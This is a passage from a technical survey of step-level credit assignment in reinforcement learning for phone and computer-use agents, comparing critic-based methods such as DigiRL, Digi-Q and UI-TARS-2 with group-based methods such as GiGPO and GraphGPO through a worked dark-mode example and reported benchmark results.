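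A critic can also give credit for progress within a failed episode. When all eight rollouts in a group fail, GRPO gives every step an advantage of zero. A critic that has learned from other, successful episodes may still assign the Display screen a higher value than the Settings screen, and so credit the step from Settings to Display. This requires the agent to have had some successes, because a critic trained only on failures will learn to predict zero for every screen.

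### Two value functions in DigiRL

In DigiRL (2024), Bai and colleagues applied this approach to Android phones running live websites. They started with AutoUI-Base, a 1.3-billion-parameter model already trained to imitate human demonstrations. In an offline phase, they ran this model on training tasks, stored its attempts, and trained the value functions and the agent on the stored data. In an online phase, the agent made new attempts on emulated phones, and they continued training on old and new attempts together. The online phase mattered partly because websites had changed since the stored attempts were collected.

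The method builds on advantage-weighted regression, which imitates past actions but gives more weight to the better ones:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_{\nu}\big[\log\pi(a\mid s,c)\,\exp(A(s,a,c)/\beta)\big].$$

Here $c$ is the instruction, $\nu$ is the distribution of stored experience, and $\beta$ controls how quickly the weight rises with the advantage. If $\beta$ is 0.1, a step with an advantage of $+0.2$ gets 7.4 times the weight of a step with an advantage of zero. If $\beta$ is 1, it gets only 1.2 times the weight. To avoid having to tune $\beta$, Bai and colleagues used a hard filter, which gives a step full weight if its advantage exceeds a threshold and no weight otherwise:

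$$\mathcal L(\pi)=-\mathbb E_{\text{filter}(\nu)}\big[\log\pi(a\mid s,c)\big].$$

This is ordinary imitation of selected steps. In the reported tests, it did about as well as the best weighted version that extensive tuning produced.

An instruction-level value function, $V^{\text{instr}}(c)$, predicts the chance of success from the instruction alone and helps choose which rollouts to learn from. Each rollout gets the score

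$$A^{\text{instr}}=R-V^{\text{instr}}(c),$$

and the trainer keeps the highest-scoring fraction. This acts as a curriculum, since successes on tasks that the agent has only begun to solve score highest. For successes, the score has the same form as the weight $1-\hat s$ in STEP, but STEP counts past successes on each task, while DigiRL predicts the rate from the wording and can do so for an instruction it has never tried. Failures always score zero or less, so they get through only if the successes leave room. (Bai and colleagues skipped this filter in the offline phase and trained on all successful rollouts.)

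A step-level value function, $V(s,c)$, estimates the chance of success from the current state. Both value functions learn from final outcomes through a cross-entropy loss, which for the step-level function is

$$\mathcal L(V)=-\mathbb E_{\nu}\big[R\log V(s,c)+(1-R)\log(1-V(s,c))\big].$$

If the same screen appears in ten rollouts and six of them succeed, this loss is lowest when the critic outputs 0.6.

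To score a step, DigiRL mixes the final outcome with the change in value. Write $T$ for the last step of the episode and $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$, which is zero until the end. The score is

$$A_t=\lambda^{T-t}R+\big(1-\lambda^{T-t}R\big)\big(V(s_{t+1},c)+r_t-V(s_t,c)\big),$$

with $\lambda=0.5$. In a success, the last step gets the full outcome, and the outcome's share halves with each step further back. The change in value makes up the rest. In a failure, the outcome terms vanish and only the change in value counts.

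The trainer keeps a step if its score exceeds $1/H$, where $H$ is the step limit. An agent whose chance of success rose from 0 to 1 in $H$ equal steps would gain $1/H$ at each step.

### Which steps the filter keeps

Suppose that a critic sees only the current screen and has learned from the four dark-mode attempts. The home screen appears in four attempts, two of which succeed, so its value is 0.5. The agent is at Settings five times, counting its return in B, and three of those visits belong to successes, which gives 0.6. In the same way, Display gets 0.67 and Network gets 0.5. The scrolled-down Network screens appear only in C, so their value is 0. With a limit of five steps, the threshold is 0.2, and DigiRL's formula gives these scores:

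| Rollout | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (success) | 0.33 | 0.53 | 1.00 | | |
| B (success) | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| C (failure) | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| D (failure) | 0.10 | 0.07 | −0.67 | | |

B's wrong turn is three steps from the end, so it scores $0.125+0.875\times(0.5-0.6)=0.04$ and the filter drops it. A's step from the same screen, opening Display, scores $0.5+0.5\times(0.67-0.6)=0.53$, and B's "go back" step scores 0.33, so the filter keeps both. The agent therefore learns B's recovery but not the detour, whereas GRPO reinforced both equally.

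The failed episodes contribute nothing. D opened Display just as A did, but that step's score of 0.07 is below the threshold. B's correct first step also falls short, at 0.16, only because B took so long to finish. Raising the step limit to 20 would lower the threshold to 0.05, so D's two correct steps and B's first step would pass, while B's wrong turn would still fail. DigiRL can therefore learn from progress in failed episodes, but only if the rollout passes the curriculum filter and the rise in value is large enough.

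The formula also gives credit to steps shortly before a success, whatever their quality. If A had scrolled pointlessly just before its final tap, the scroll would have scored about 0.5.

### What DigiRL gained

Bai and colleagues trained and tested DigiRL on two sets of tasks from the Android in the Wild dataset. In the General set, the agent has up to 10 steps to carry out basic app tasks or answer questions such as what a restaurant has on its menu. In the Web Shopping set, it has up to 20 steps to find products on retailers' websites. Online training began with 608 stored rollouts for General and 528 for Web Shopping, and added about 1,000 new ones for each. Bai and colleagues compared DigiRL with filtered behaviour cloning, which imitates every step of every successful rollout and uses no value function. The table gives success rates on 96 test instructions from each set, averaged over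 three runs for offline training and two for online training.

| | General | Web Shopping |
|---|---|---|
| AutoUI-Base before training | 14.6% | 17.7% |
| Filtered cloning, offline only | 50.7% | 45.8% |
| DigiRL, offline only | 62.8% | 45.8% |
| Filtered cloning, offline then online | 61.5% | 57.8% |
| DigiRL, offline then online | 71.9% | 67.2% |

DigiRL's lead of about ten points amounts to only about ten of 96 instructions, and there were only two runs. But the lead appears on both sets, and it was also at least ten points on the training instructions. Most of the improvement over AutoUI-Base comes from imitating successes, which filtered cloning also does.

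Bai and colleagues' ablations on Web Shopping separate the effects of the value functions. They attribute an improvement of about 12% to the step-level scores, and a similar improvement to training the critics with cross-entropy instead of squared error. They also found that the curriculum made learning about 25% faster. These figures are not strictly comparable, but they are consistent with the ablations of STEP, where choosing the right tasks mattered more than how the trainer assigned credit.

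Episode lengths give more direct evidence that the step-level filter removes detours. On General, DigiRL's successful test episodes averaged 4.4 and 5.0 steps in its two runs, compared with 6.6 and 6.1 for filtered cloning. The pattern was less clear on Web Shopping, where the averages were 7.2 and 6.6 steps for DigiRL and 6.9 and 9.6 for filtered cloning.

### Scoring actions the agent never took

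With a state-value function, the trainer can rate only the action the agent took, because it needs to see the next screen. A Q-function takes the action as an input, so it can rate both opening Display and opening Network from a single stored screenshot of Settings. In *Digi-Q*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a Q-function for Android agents entirely from stored rollouts.

The difficulty is making the function respond to the action. Bai and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, could answer questions about a screen but often failed to predict whether a click would open a new page. A Q-function that uses such a model's internal features can ignore the action and give every action on a screen nearly the same value.

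They therefore fine-tuned the model first. For every stored step, they checked whether the next screenshot differed from the current one by more than a set amount, and trained the model to predict the answer from the current screen and the action. These labels can be computed automatically, but they are crude. Opening Network changes the screen as much as opening Display, so the model learns what an action does to the screen but not whether it helps with the task.

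They then froze the model and trained a small network on its features, which left only about 1% of the parameters to train. The small network learned by temporal-difference learning, in which the target for a step is the estimated value of the next state instead of the episode's final outcome:

$$J_Q=\mathbb E\big[(Q(s,a)-r-\gamma\bar V(s'))^2\big],\qquad J_V=\mathbb E\big[(V(s)-\bar Q(s,a'))^2\big].$$

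Here $s'$ is the next state, $a'$ is an action sampled from the policy, and the bars mark slowly updated copies of the two functions, which keep the targets from changing too quickly.

The dark-mode attempts help explain why the choice of target matters. DigiRL's critic gives Network a value of 0.5 because one of the two attempts that went there succeeded. Temporal-difference learning instead asks where Network led. One attempt went back to Settings and the other scrolled to no effect, so Network is worth half as much as Settings. From Settings, the agent chose Display three times and Network twice. If $v$ is the value of Settings, then

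$$v=0.6\times0.67+0.4\times\tfrac12v,$$

which gives 0.5 for Settings and 0.25 for Network. The gap between Display and Network grows from 0.17 to 0.42, because B's eventual success no longer counts fully in Network's favour.

Temporal-difference learning can also combine the good parts of different attempts. D found the quickest route to Display and B made the right tap there, so the values favour a three-step solution even without A. Bai and colleagues show an agent doing this on a shopping task, where a long success and a short failure in the stored data led to a short success. The weakness is that if the critic overrates Settings, part of the error spreads to every screen that leads to it.

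They sampled 16 possible actions for each stored screen, ranked them with the Q-function, and trained the agent to imitate the best one if its Q-value exceeded the screen's value. None of these actions had to be run on a phone. The table compares the results with those of filtered cloning and DigiRL.

| | General | Web Shopping |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered cloning, offline | 54.5% | 43.8% |
| DigiRL, offline | 59.0% | 47.6% |
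| Digi-Q, offline | 71.2% | 58.0% |
| DigiRL, with online interaction | 74.5% | 57.3% |

Digi-Q roughly matched online DigiRL without any new interaction. (Some of the shopping scores are lower than in the 2024 experiments. Bai and colleagues attribute this mainly to one retailer's website, which often blocked the agent, and another's, which did not accept the Enter key.)

The ablations, all on Web Shopping, suggest that a Q-function alone is not enough. With the unmodified LLaVA features, the agent scored 31.9%, not far above the 25.0% of the agent that had collected the data. With features from two smaller models, it scored 47.6%, the same as offline DigiRL. Digi-Q's lead therefore depended on features trained to respond to actions. Training the critic on final outcomes instead of next-state values reduced the score to 37.5%.

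How the trainer uses the critic matters just as much. With the same Q-function, REINFORCE reached 37.5%, while advantage-weighted regression reached 19.4%, which was worse than no training. Bai and colleagues suggest that advantage-weighted regression stays too close to the actions in the data, while REINFORCE becomes unstable when it lowers the probability of actions with negative advantages.

Digi-Q's critic learned from a fixed set of rollouts. Bai and colleagues expect online use to require further work, because the critic's estimates may become unreliable as the agent's behaviour becomes less like the behaviour in the stored data.

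### Generalized advantage estimation

The usual way to train a critic and an agent together is PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), from which GRPO takes its clipped objective. PPO normally computes advantages with generalized advantage estimation, or GAE, which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015. It starts from the one-step value difference

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

and adds up the differences from the current step to the end of the episode, giving less weight to later ones:

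$$\hat A_t=\sum_{k\ge0}(\gamma\lambda)^k\,\delta_{t+k}.$$

If $\lambda=0$, only the one-step difference remains. If $\lambda=1$ and there is no discounting, the intermediate values cancel and leave the final reward minus $V(s_t)$, which is the Monte Carlo estimate. DigiRL uses a simplified formula that mixes these two extremes and leaves out the multi-step estimates between them.

With DigiRL's values for the dark-mode screens, GAE without discounting scores two of the steps as follows:

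| | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=0.5$ | $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| B opens Network | −0.10 | +0.01 | +0.40 |
| D opens Display | +0.07 | −0.27 | −0.60 |

Both steps have the correct sign only at $\lambda=0$, where the estimate relies entirely on the critic. At $\lambda=1$ the critic is just a baseline, which can reduce noise across many rollouts but can't separate B's wrong turn from the success that followed.

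### UI-TARS-2

ByteDance Seed's *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes the largest of these efforts to train a screen agent with a critic. The model has 230 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active at a time, and learns with PPO. Its rewards depend mainly on the final outcome, with extra terms that reward correct formatting and penalize excessive length.

In this kind of training, the critic estimates a value at every token rather than every screen, and an episode can contain many thousands of tokens. Some of those tokens come from the environment, not the agent. *ClawGym II* (2026), which trains other kinds of software agents with PPO, masks them out of both the advantages and the critic's loss.

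Long sequences create a problem for GAE. If $\lambda$ is 0.95, a reward 100 tokens away has a weight of 0.006, and one 1,000 tokens away has practically none. The developers of UI-TARS-2 responded with two changes. The first, decoupled GAE, uses different values of $\lambda$ for the agent and the critic. The critic's training target is

$$\hat G_t=V(s_t)+\sum_{k\ge0}(\gamma\lambda_{\text{critic}})^k\,\delta_{t+k},$$

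while the agent's advantages use $\lambda_{\text{policy}}$. If $\lambda_{\text{critic}}$ is 1, for example, the critic learns from the actual return however far away the reward is, and the agent can still use a lower $\lambda$ to reduce noise.

The other change, length-adaptive GAE, raises the agent's $\lambda$ for longer sequences:

$$\lambda_{\text{policy}}=1-\frac{1}{\alpha\,l},\qquad\alpha=0.05,$$

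where $l$ is the length of the sequence. This gives 0.8 for 100 tokens, 0.98 for 1,000 and 0.998 for 10,000. The weights in GAE add up to roughly $1/(1-\lambda)$, which here equals $\alpha l$, so the advantage always looks ahead over about 5% of the sequence.

In a sequence of 10,000 tokens, the final reward contributes directly to the first token's advantage with a weight of about two billionths. Early steps in a long episode therefore get nearly all their credit from changes in the critic's estimates, so the method can work only if those estimates are good.

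In preliminary experiments, the critic's value estimates were often negatively correlated with the rewards, so it tended to predict higher returns for episodes that went on to do worse. The developers added a value pretraining stage, in which they hold the agent fixed, collect its responses, and train the critic on the actual returns until the critic's error is low. With this stage, the agent earned higher rewards throughout training on tasks that required finding information in a browser.

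UI-TARS-2 also provides some evidence that critics can reuse experience across interfaces. In one experiment, the developers trained an agent to find information through two interfaces, one limited to screen actions and one that added system tools. A critic shared between the two predicted returns better than critics trained on either interface alone.

Reinforcement learning raised the model's scores on three benchmarks:

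| | Before reinforcement learning | UI-TARS-2 |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 43.0% | 47.5% |
| AndroidWorld | 64.6% | 73.3% |
| Online-Mind2Web | 83.7% | 88.2% |

Most of the screen tasks in this training took place in a web browser, so the gains on desktop and phone tasks show that some of the learning transferred. But these figures don't measure the critic's own contribution, because they cover the whole reinforcement-learning stage, and the final model also averages the parameters of several agents that the developers trained separately for different kinds of task.

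The report's comparison of PPO with GRPO is more relevant. PPO produced higher and steadier rewards on both browser task sets, so the developers chose it. However, the comparison was preliminary and covers rewards during training, not scores on separate tests. Model judges assigned those rewards, so a higher reward may not always mean a better agent.

In a later comparison, PPO did not show the same advantage over GRPO. Gan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Android Coach*, gave PPO and GRPO the same training time on UI-TARS-1.5-7B and averaged the test results over three runs. PPO scored 35.0% on AndroidLab, a set of 138 phone tasks, and GRPO scored 34.8%. On AndroidWorld, PPO scored 37.4% and GRPO 38.2%. Both differences are smaller than the variation between runs. The critic in UI-TARS-2 may have benefited from more careful preparation or much more data, but using a critic doesn't guarantee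 better results than using a group mean.

### Costly, and wrong at first

*Building Autonomous GUI Navigation via Agentic-Q Estimation and Step-Wise Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that PPO typically uses a critic about as large as the agent, which adds substantially to memory and computation.

The amount of compute a critic needs depends on its design, though. DigiRL's critics were two-layer networks on top of image features it already had. When Bai and colleagues tried training a whole vision-language model as Digi-Q's critic, the result was worse and took more compute. They checked its advantage estimates against human labels for 483 states and found that beyond a certain point, more training made it less accurate. Rollouts for screen agents also take a lot of compute, so a critic can reduce the total if it saves enough of them.

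A more serious objection is that an untrained critic's early errors can derail the agent before it has learned anything useful, as several teams have found. Gan and colleagues compared three critics. The one with no prior training diverged, and the one first trained on online rollouts became unstable once the agent began to learn. Only the one pretrained on labelled steps converged steadily.

In *Online Dense Reinforcement Learning with Planning-Grounding Agent for UI Navigation*, Duan, Gatmiry and colleagues (2026) at Apple trained an eight-billion-parameter model to plan actions on virtual iPhones. They similarly found that training it jointly with the critic from the start was highly unstable. They now train the critic alone for 15 updates before the agent starts to learn, then give it a learning rate 100 times the agent's so that it can keep up with the agent's changing behaviour.

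This instability occurs even though Duan and colleagues use GAE with $\lambda=1$, which makes the critic only a baseline. Its errors do not bias the average gradient, but they can add a lot of noise. If the critic estimates the value of Settings at 0.1 when it is really 0.6, a success through Network gets an advantage of $+0.9$ and a failure gets only $-0.1$. Training then strongly reinforces whatever the agent happened to do in its successes, and the errors cancel only over many rollouts.

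Training on final outcomes causes another problem, which *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) calls value flattening and studies in language models generally. An episode with one reward at the end gives the critic the same target at every state, even though the true chance of success changes along the way. In rollout B, the target is 1 on the home screen, on the Network screen and just before the final tap. Other rollouts that visit the Network screen should lower that screen's value. But if the critic has few rollouts and enough capacity to distinguish each one, it can fit the data by giving every state in an episode the same value. Its values then can't be used to tell which steps in the episode helped.

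Many developers still train agents without a value function, perhaps because of these problems. In May 2026, *PRO-CUA* described filtered behaviour cloning, which DigiRL had beaten two years earlier, as the prevailing way to train computer-use agents.

### Newer critics for screen agents

Gan and colleagues applied Digi-Q's central idea to online training. In their system, Android Coach, the agent performs one action on each screen, as usual. Afterwards, it proposes several actions for every screen it visited, and a Q-function scores them without running them on the phone. The advantage of each of the $k$ proposed actions is its Q-value minus the average of the others:

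$$\hat A^i=Q(s,a^i)-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\ne i}Q(s,a^j).$$

Suppose the agent proposes four actions at Settings. Three open Display, with a Q-value of 0.8, and one opens Network, with a Q-value of 0.3. Subtracting the average Q-value of the other three actions gives each Display action $0.8-0.63=+0.17$ and the Network action $0.3-0.8=-0.5$. The agent learns about both options from one visit, and the method needs no separate state-value function.

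This makes sense because, in their set-up, starting, resetting and operating the phone emulators took 1.7 times as long as loading and running the model. Scoring four actions per screen instead of one increased training time by 62%, but running all four on emulators would have taken far longer. The full system also adds a judge that scores each executed step, so the critic learns from more than the final outcome.

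| | AndroidLab | AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B before training | 31.9% | 32.8% |
| One action per screen, no step judge | 34.8% | 36.8% |
| Four actions per screen, no step judge | 37.0% | 39.1% |
| Eight actions per screen, no step judge | 37.0% | 39.4% |
| Android Coach, with step judge | 39.4% | 41.1% |

With one action per screen, the critic does about as well as PPO or GRPO. Scoring more actions per screen adds just over two points on each benchmark, and the judge adds about two more. Gan and colleagues calculate that Android Coach is 1.4 times as efficient as PPO or GRPO at reaching the same success rate. The training tasks included randomised versions of AndroidWorld tasks and other tasks collected for AndroidLab, so the gains may be smaller on unfamiliar apps.

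*Building Autonomous GUI Navigation* also trains a Q-function as a binary classifier on the agent's own rollouts, then uses it to guide step-level updates.

Duan and colleagues write that no earlier screen agent had learned a value function for step-level credit, but both DigiRL and UI-TARS-2 had done so. Their own contribution lies in what the critic has to predict. A model judges every step as well as the final outcome, and the critic learns the value

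$$V(s_t)=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[R_T+\sum_{k=t}^{T}\big(\tfrac12\big)^{k-t}r_k\;\Big|\;s_t\Big],$$

where $r_k$ is the reward for step $k$ and $R_T$ is the reward for the final outcome. Each step reward counts for half as much with every step of distance, so the critic has to predict only the next few. The final reward keeps its full weight at every step, which allows an unusual early action to earn credit if it leads to success.

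After 336 updates, the agent trained on final rewards alone had improved from 16.7% to 21.6% on UINavBench, a test on real iPhone apps, and from 4.7% to 19.8% on AndroidWorld. The agent trained on step rewards as well reached 32.4% and 32.8%. On iOSWorld, which uses artificial apps, it scored only 2.3%, compared with 7.5% for final rewards alone. These results support using step rewards, at least on real apps. They do not show whether a critic is the best way to use them, because both agents were trained with a critic and Duan and colleagues did not train a version with GRPO.

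Duan and colleagues also tried a method called GiGPPO, which gives the critic evidence from other attempts at the same task. For each screen, it finds the most similar-looking screen in the other rollouts. They matched similar screens because exact matches were too rare to compare directly, almost never recurring in the four or eight rollouts per task. The critic receives a representation of the matched screen, the return that followed it, and a measure of how much the two screens differ, so it can learn to rely less on poor matches. Halfway through training, GiGPPO scored 30.4% on UINavBench, compared with 25.5% for the ordinary critic, but by the end it scored 28.4%, compared with 32.4%. It finished about level with the ordinary critic on AndroidWorld, at 31.9%, and ahead on iOSWorld, at 9.8%.

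## Comparing actions taken from the same screen

Attempts at the same task often pass through the same screens. In the dark-mode example, the agent reaches Settings five times, choosing Display three times and Network twice. A trainer can compare what followed each choice without training a critic or running the agent again.

Every choice in such a comparison comes from the same agent working on the same task. The comparison uses the rollouts' actual outcomes, so it doesn't need a second model, whose estimates could be wrong. Each recurring screen also gets its own baseline, which is the average result of all visits to that screen. For the Display screen, this average predicts the agent's result from there better than GRPO's average over whole rollouts.

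### How GiGPO works

Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, turned this idea into GiGPO, an extension of GRPO. The trainer runs several attempts at one task from the same starting state and first computes GRPO's advantage for each rollout, written $A^E(\tau_i)$. The divisor $F$ is either the standard deviation, as in GRPO, or simply 1. The trainer then looks for anchor states, which are states that recur, either in different rollouts or within one. It gives each step the discounted return

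$$R_t^{(i)}=\sum_{k=t}^{T}\gamma^{k-t}r_k^{(i)},$$

which is $\gamma^{T-t}$ in a success and 0 in a failure if the only reward is a 1 for success at the end. All steps taken from the same anchor state $\tilde s$ form a group $G(\tilde s)$, and each step's advantage is relative to that group:

$$A^S(a_t^{(i)})=\frac{R_t^{(i)}-\operatorname{mean}_{G(\tilde s)}(R)}{F_{G(\tilde s)}}.$$

The final advantage is the weighted sum $A^E(\tau_i)+\omega A^S(a_t^{(i)})$, which replaces GRPO's advantage in the clipped objective. Feng and colleagues set $\omega$ to 1 and did not tune it. A state that occurs only once has a step advantage of zero.

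With $\gamma=0.9$, the dark-mode attempts give these figures before any division by the standard deviation:

| Screen (mean return) | Action | Return | Difference from mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings (0.506) | A opens Display | 0.9 | +0.39 |
| | B opens Network | 0.729 | +0.22 |
| | B opens Display on its second visit | 0.9 | +0.39 |
| | C opens Network | 0 | −0.51 |
| | D opens Display | 0 | −0.51 |
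| Display (0.667) | A and B tap the toggle | 1 | +0.33 |
| | D changes the font size | 0 | −0.67 |
| Network (0.405) | B goes back | 0.81 | +0.41 |
| | C scrolls | 0 | −0.41 |

At Settings, Display averages $+0.09$ and Network $-0.14$. Adding the undivided episode advantages brings the averages to $+0.26$ and $-0.14$, compared with $+0.17$ and 0 from the episode advantages alone. The discount accounts for part of the gap between the two actions. Without it, B's wrong turn and its later correction would both have a return of 1, and GiGPO would score them the same.

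GiGPO compares actions taken from the same screen, but it still scores each one by how its own rollout ended, so the scores can be misleading. D's first choice at Settings, opening Display, was right, but it scores $-0.51$ because D changed the font size on the next screen. B's wrong turn scores $+0.22$. Errors like these average out only over many rollouts. If every rollout fails, all the returns are zero and no action scores better than another at any screen.

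Dividing by the standard deviation also exaggerates small differences in small groups. In a group of two, the results are always $+1$ and $-1$, however small the difference between the returns. If two rollouts leave the same screen and both succeed, but one takes one extra step, their returns might be 0.9 and 0.81. After division, the slower success gets the same $-1$ as a failure would. Feng and colleagues found that setting $F=1$, which skips the division, worked better on their harder tasks and made little difference on the others.

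### Results without screenshots

Feng and colleagues ran their main experiments in two text environments. In ALFWorld, the agent has up to 50 steps to complete a simulated household chore, such as heating an egg and putting it on the countertop. WebShop simulates a shopping website with over a million products, where the agent has up to 15 steps to find and buy a suitable one. In both, the agent reads a written description of its surroundings and chooses from a list of permitted actions. The table gives success rates for Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, averaged over three runs. The group methods used eight rollouts per task.

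| | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, with a critic | 54.4% | 80.4% | 51.5% | 68.7% |
| GRPO | 72.8% | 77.6% | 56.8% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO, divided by standard deviation | 86.7% | 90.8% | 65.0% | 72.8% |
| GiGPO, $F=1$ | 86.1% | 90.2% | 67.4% | 75.2% |

These gains are large, and the method adds almost no training time. Finding the groups and computing the extra advantages took about half a second per update, compared with 363 seconds for everything else.

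In ALFWorld, more than 65% of states recurred, which gave GiGPO many actions to compare. Early in training, over a fifth of the states had ten or more visits, which Feng and colleagues attribute to invalid actions and loops. By the end, most states had between six and eight visits because all eight rollouts were following much the same path. When every rollout takes the same action from a state, there is no alternative to compare it with, so GiGPO's comparisons are most useful while the agent is still making varied mistakes.

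Feng and colleagues also trained a small vision-language model on two games that it saw as images. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, GiGPO reached 81.0% and GRPO 67.1%. In a card game that involves building a sum, GiGPO reached 100% and GRPO 86.9%. The images were not screenshots of software, and the same position in Sokoban looks the same every time.

### When two screens count as the same

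In a text environment, a lookup table can find repeated states almost instantly. Screenshots rarely match exactly, because the clock in a phone's status bar changes every minute, an advert may differ between visits, and scrolling a list by a few pixels alters most of the image. Duan and colleagues found almost no exact matches in their iPhone rollouts. Without matches, GiGPO reduces to GRPO, so it may add nothing on real screens. Feng and colleagues present this reduction as a guarantee that performance will not fall below GRPO's.

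Accepting near matches between screens can group different situations together and separate similar ones. A Wi-Fi switch 120 pixels wide and 60 high covers about 0.3% of a 1080-by-2400 screen, probably close to the area the clock covers, so a threshold loose enough to ignore the clock may also ignore whether the Wi-Fi is on. A slightly scrolled list can fail the same test although almost nothing important has changed.

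A false match does limited harm to GiGPO. Suppose a trainer merges two situations with equal numbers of visits, and the agent succeeds 30% of the time in one and 80% in the other. The shared baseline is 0.55, so every action in the harder situation scores 0.25 too low, but the ranking of those actions stays the same. A baseline that does not depend on the action adds noise but no bias. Some harm remains because an early choice can affect which later visits join the group, as B's detour did at Settings, and dividing by the standard deviation distorts the scores further.

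The evidence from real software is limited and mixed. In Chen and colleagues' OSWorld experiments, a version of GiGPO improved one agent by about four points but did not help a stronger one. The ClawGUI project has also tested GiGPO on phones.

Qi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *STAPO*, used looser matching for agents that answer questions with a search engine. They treated two observations as the same state if their text similarity, based on the longest matching subsequence, was at least 0.9. With a three-billion-parameter model, their agents answered 43.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 42.1% for GiGPO. This is weak evidence about the effect of looser matching, because STAPO also changes the training objective. In ALFWorld and WebShop, Qi and colleagues used exact matches.

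Their main idea is to compare how uncertain the agent was on different visits to the same state. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. If $H$ is the average entropy over the tokens of a step, the normalised entropy is

$$H_n=\frac{H-\operatorname{mean}_{G(\tilde s)}(H)}{\operatorname{std}_{G(\tilde s)}(H)}.$$

A menu with twenty plausible options produces high entropy on every visit, so high entropy alone doesn't show that anything went wrong. Entropy that is unusually high or low for that menu is more suspicious. Qi and colleagues found that steps with such unusual entropy tended to have poor returns and to make less use of the goal and history. On these steps, they add a reward that increases with how much the model's output depends on the goal and history. They also add a penalty to keep the model from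 earning this reward by giving worse answers when the goal and history are hidden.

STAPO raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from GiGPO's 86.7% to 92.2% on ALFWorld, and from 65.0% to 69.0% on WebShop. Selecting steps by ordinary rather than normalised entropy gave 89.6% and 67.2%, so the comparison within each state accounts for roughly half the gain. STAPO can also learn before the first success. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on WebShop, GiGPO's success rate stayed at zero because it had no successes to learn from, but STAPO's additional reward let the agent start learning. However, normalised entropy needs repeated visits to the same state as much as GiGPO does, and Qi and colleagues report only pilot results for agents that see images.

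### Separating visits by their history

Two screens can match perfectly even when the agent has done different things before reaching them. Suppose the task is to turn on dark mode and then airplane mode. The agent should open Display on its first visit to Settings and Network on its second, though the two screens may look almost identical. *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization* (2026) addresses this problem by considering the preceding steps when it forms groups.

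Comparing only visits with the same previous screen makes the groups smaller. In the dark-mode example, four of the visits to Settings come from the home screen, while B's second visit comes from Network. Separating them lowers the average for Display from $+0.09$ to $+0.04$ and raises the average for Network from $-0.14$ to $-0.04$. B's correction is then alone in its group and gets no step advantage. As a compromise, a trainer can use a hierarchy of groups, comparing each step partly with everything done from the same screen and partly with the few steps that also share its history.

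Rollout trees are another way to organise the comparison. They merge rollouts while their steps match and compare the branches where they diverge. *RTMC* (2026) uses such trees to assign step-level credit. If a branch includes only rollouts with exactly the same history, A and D are on one branch at Settings and B and C are on the other. Each branch has one success and one failure, so without discounting the tree shows no difference between Display and Network, and more rollouts are needed to separate them.

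A trainer can compare actions from the same screen by running several continuations from that point. Feng and colleagues considered sampling extra actions at every state but rejected it as requiring too much computation, since each action needs another call to the model and the trainer still has to find out where it leads. For a screen agent, the trainer also has to restore the machine each time. Chai and colleagues' checkpoints make this practical in a test environment that the trainer controls. Even then, it makes sense to branch only at a few uncertain steps, because each branch may need many more steps before it ends in success or failure.

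### Joining the rollouts into a map

None of this fixes the problem in D, where a correct step is still blamed for a later mistake. *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* estimates that, early in training on ALFWorld, about 22% of the steps in failed rollouts made progress, while about 65% of the steps in successful ones did not.

Its method, GraphGPO, stops judging a step by how its own rollout ended. It merges all the rollouts of a task into one map, in which each distinct state is a point and each step is an arrow to the next state. The distance $d(s)$ is the smallest number of steps from state $s$ to success along arrows that at least one rollout followed. (The method also allows steps to have different costs, but the experiments give every step a cost of 1.) A step that leads to state $s'$ then earns

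$$R^G=r_{\text{succ}}\,\omega^{\,d(s')+1},$$

where $r_{\text{succ}}$ is the reward for success and $\omega$, between 0 and 1, is now a discount on distance. States with no known route to success get the largest finite distance on the map plus one. GraphGPO compares these rewards among all the arrows that leave the same state, divides by their standard deviation, and adds GRPO's episode advantage.

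In the dark-mode example, the Display screen is one step from success, Settings is two and Network is three. It doesn't matter that D never finished, because A and B have shown that the Display screen leads to success. If the trainer counts each distinct move once, opening Display gets $+1$ at Settings and opening Network gets $-1$, whichever rollout they came from:

| Step | Map | Episode | Total |
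|---|---|---|---|
| A opens Display | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| B opens Network | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| C opens Network | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| D opens Display | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| D changes the font size | −1 | −1 | −2 |

GraphGPO therefore no longer punishes D's correct step or rewards B's wrong turn. It does not reward D's step or punish B's, however, because the episode advantage is still negative for D and positive for B.

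*Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* reports these success rates, with fresh runs of GRPO and GiGPO for comparison:

| | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.9% | 83.3% | 71.4% | 75.0% |
| GiGPO | 90.9% | 94.3% | 73.8% | 78.4% |
| GraphGPO | 92.7% | 95.3% | 78.7% | 80.3% |

Both environments give the agent more information here than in Feng and colleagues' experiments. In ALFWorld, for example, each observation includes the agent's location and what it is holding. With these changes, GiGPO keeps its large lead over GRPO on ALFWorld, but its lead on WebShop shrinks from between seven and eleven points in the original results to about three. Some of GiGPO's advantage on WebShop may therefore have come from compensating for poor observations. GraphGPO's lead over GiGPO is small on ALFWorld and larger on WebShop. With the smaller model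 and only four rollouts per task, GraphGPO scored 74.1% on WebShop, higher than GRPO's score with eight rollouts.

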